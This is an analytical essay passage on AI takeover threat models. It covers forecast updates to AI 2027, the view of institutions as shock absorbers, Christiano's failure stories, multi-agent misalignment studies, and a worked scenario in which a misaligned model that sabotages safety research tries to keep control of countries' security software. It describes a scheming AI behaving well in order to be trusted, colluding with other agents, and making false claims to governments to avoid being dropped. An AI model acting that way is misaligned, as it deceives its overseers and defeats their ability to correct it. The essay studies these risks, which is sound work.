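The group has revised its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI that outperforms people generally, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the story's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%.

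In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They inferred from a METR estimate that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

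Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defenders are better off with more time, so the new forecast weakens Buterin's case if nothing else changes. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the group that made the forecast wants one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The last of these is close to what Buterin had recommended.

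### Institutions as shock absorbers

More optimistic writers expect institutions to cope with the shocks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and safety rules slow them further where mistakes are dangerous. They want society to become more resilient and recommend familiar controls such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on a system's permissions. They think nobody would give an AI great power until it had proved reliable in less important work.

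This directly contradicts the fourth premise. It is most convincing for accidents and misuse, which institutions can learn from because they occur repeatedly and most are survivable. A good record in less important work is weaker evidence about a scheming model, which would behave well there to be promoted. In *AI 2027*, each week without treachery makes people trust the AI more.

Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but adds that institutions themselves adapt to AI's abilities and to the incentives it creates. Many institutions rely on the effort of applying or commenting to keep demand manageable. Anyone could always have sent a public agency hundreds of comments or applications, but few people had the time. With AI, this takes so little time that submissions can overwhelm an agency whose rules have not changed. The agency may then use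 AI to read them, which handles the volume but makes the agency dependent on the technology it was supposed to check.

Competition can also lead institutions to remove their own safeguards. In *AI 2027*, America and China waive regulations in special economic zones so that AI can build factories faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that real governments rarely abandon safety rules so readily. The disagreement is about how governments behave under competitive pressure. Evidence that regulation slowed past technologies could settle this only if those technologies created similar pressure.

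### Harm without an opponent

The takeover argument assumes AI systems that want control, but AI could also go badly without them. In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described two kinds of failure. In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Companies use it to increase profit, and police forces use it to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first this helps. Later, the easiest way to reduce complaints is to suppress them or hide the failures that cause them. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, even though no AI system set out to take it from them.

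In Christiano's second story, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and it keeps them because they behave well in order to gain it. They may wait until a war, a natural disaster or some other crisis causes many automated systems to fail together, when people depend on automation too much to recover. Random disturbance gives the attackers their opportunity in this story, though it helps defenders when it exposes a plan.

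Competitive pressure can also make AI less safe without any hidden aims. Suppose ten companies of equal size sell AI services. Nine take precautions that limit their growth to 5% a month, and the tenth skips them and grows by 10% a month. The careless company's market share rises from 10% to 25% after two years and 51% after four. No company has changed its behaviour, and none needs to intend harm, but the typical AI system in use has become less safe.

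The other companies would probably respond. They could copy the careless one, which would bring the harm sooner, or persuade a regulator to require the precautions of everyone, which would remove the careless company's advantage. Market pressure, unlike a hostile AI, isn't aimed at gaps in the monitoring, although a company that profits from avoiding the rules might look for them.

### Good agents, bad groups

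Experiments with groups of AI agents show smaller versions of the same problem. Großmann cites a study in which Shen and colleagues compared single agents with multi-agent organisations. The models they used were trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The organisations were better at achieving business goals, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less closely.

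Adding agents can make it less likely that anyone checks for a danger. If one agent working alone checks 90% of the time, and each of five agents in a team independently checks 30% of the time, at least one member of the team checks 83% of the time. If all five skip the check in the same situations, because each expects another to do it, the figure falls to 30%.

Users who share resources could also do worse if each has their own agent than if one agent serves everyone. Economists have long known one way this can happen. Suppose four users each have an agent, and each agent can take an extra unit of a shared resource. Taking a unit gives the agent's own user 10 points but takes 4 points from every user, including its own. That user ends up 6 points better off, whatever the other agents do. But if all four agents take a unit, each user gains 10 points and loses 16. A single agent working for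 all four users would leave the units alone, because each one would gain the group 10 points and lose it 16.

Each agent in this example serves its user faithfully, so making it more faithful would not help. Großmann concludes more generally that alignment does not compose, meaning that a system of aligned parts may not itself be aligned. In another study Großmann cites, agents' tendency to conform drove whole populations towards the opposite of each agent's default position. In a third, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decision, although the models and instructions stayed the same.

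Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies showed that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. The studies show that safety training for individuals does not guarantee good behaviour in groups, but not how often groups behave badly. Großmann argues that aligning the group as a whole would not remove the difficulty, because it returns when that group meets other groups, institutions and changing incentives. A measure that makes one group safer can still be worth having, even if it does not solve the problem at every level.

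The same evidence also counts somewhat against the second premise of the takeover argument. Hostile agents, like good ones, may duplicate work, neglect checks or pursue conflicting goals, so they do not automatically form effective conspiracies. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues that Großmann describes, agents with private channels sometimes discussed colluding but did not go on to do it. But thousands of copies of one model may share an aim more closely than the agents in these experiments did, and a more capable model may be better at organising them.

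### One scenario, three responses

Both *AI 2027* and its successor change many things at once, so a simpler scenario shows more clearly how much depends on other people. Suppose a misaligned model supplies security software to 20 countries, and can take over if it still controls the software in at least 15 of them at the end of the year. Halfway through the year, someone leaks a memo with evidence that the model has been sabotaging safety research. The model, its plan and the memo are the same in every version of this scenario, and only the countries' behaviour differs.

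| Step | Countries are passive | Countries act for unrelated reasons | Countries respond to the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model passes its tests | All 20 buy the software | All 20 buy the software | All 20 buy the software |
| 2. The memo leaks | Nobody acts | Nobody acts | **Each country has a 50% chance of leaving** |
| 3. Contracts come up for renewal | All 20 renew | Each has a 10% chance of leaving over price | The rest renew |
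| 4. The model still controls at least 15 | Certain | 99% | 2% |
| 5. The model attacks | It succeeds | It almost always succeeds | It rarely has the chance |

The outcome changes at step 2, in the third column. The unrelated departures in the second column hardly matter, because the model can lose five countries and still succeed, and it loses only two on average. If it needed all 20, the same departures would reduce its chance of success to 12%, and the outcome would usually change at step 3 instead.

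The 2% figure assumes that the countries decide independently. If they all follow one government's lead, and that government has a 50% chance of dismissing the memo, the model keeps all 20 countries half the time.

The figure also assumes that the model does not react. In Veld's story, Agent-4 tells governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. If a claim like that reduced each country's chance of leaving from 50% to 20%, the model would keep at least 15 countries 80% of the time. The countries also need a safe alternative. If those that leave all switch to a second misaligned model that would cooperate with the first, leaving does not protect them.
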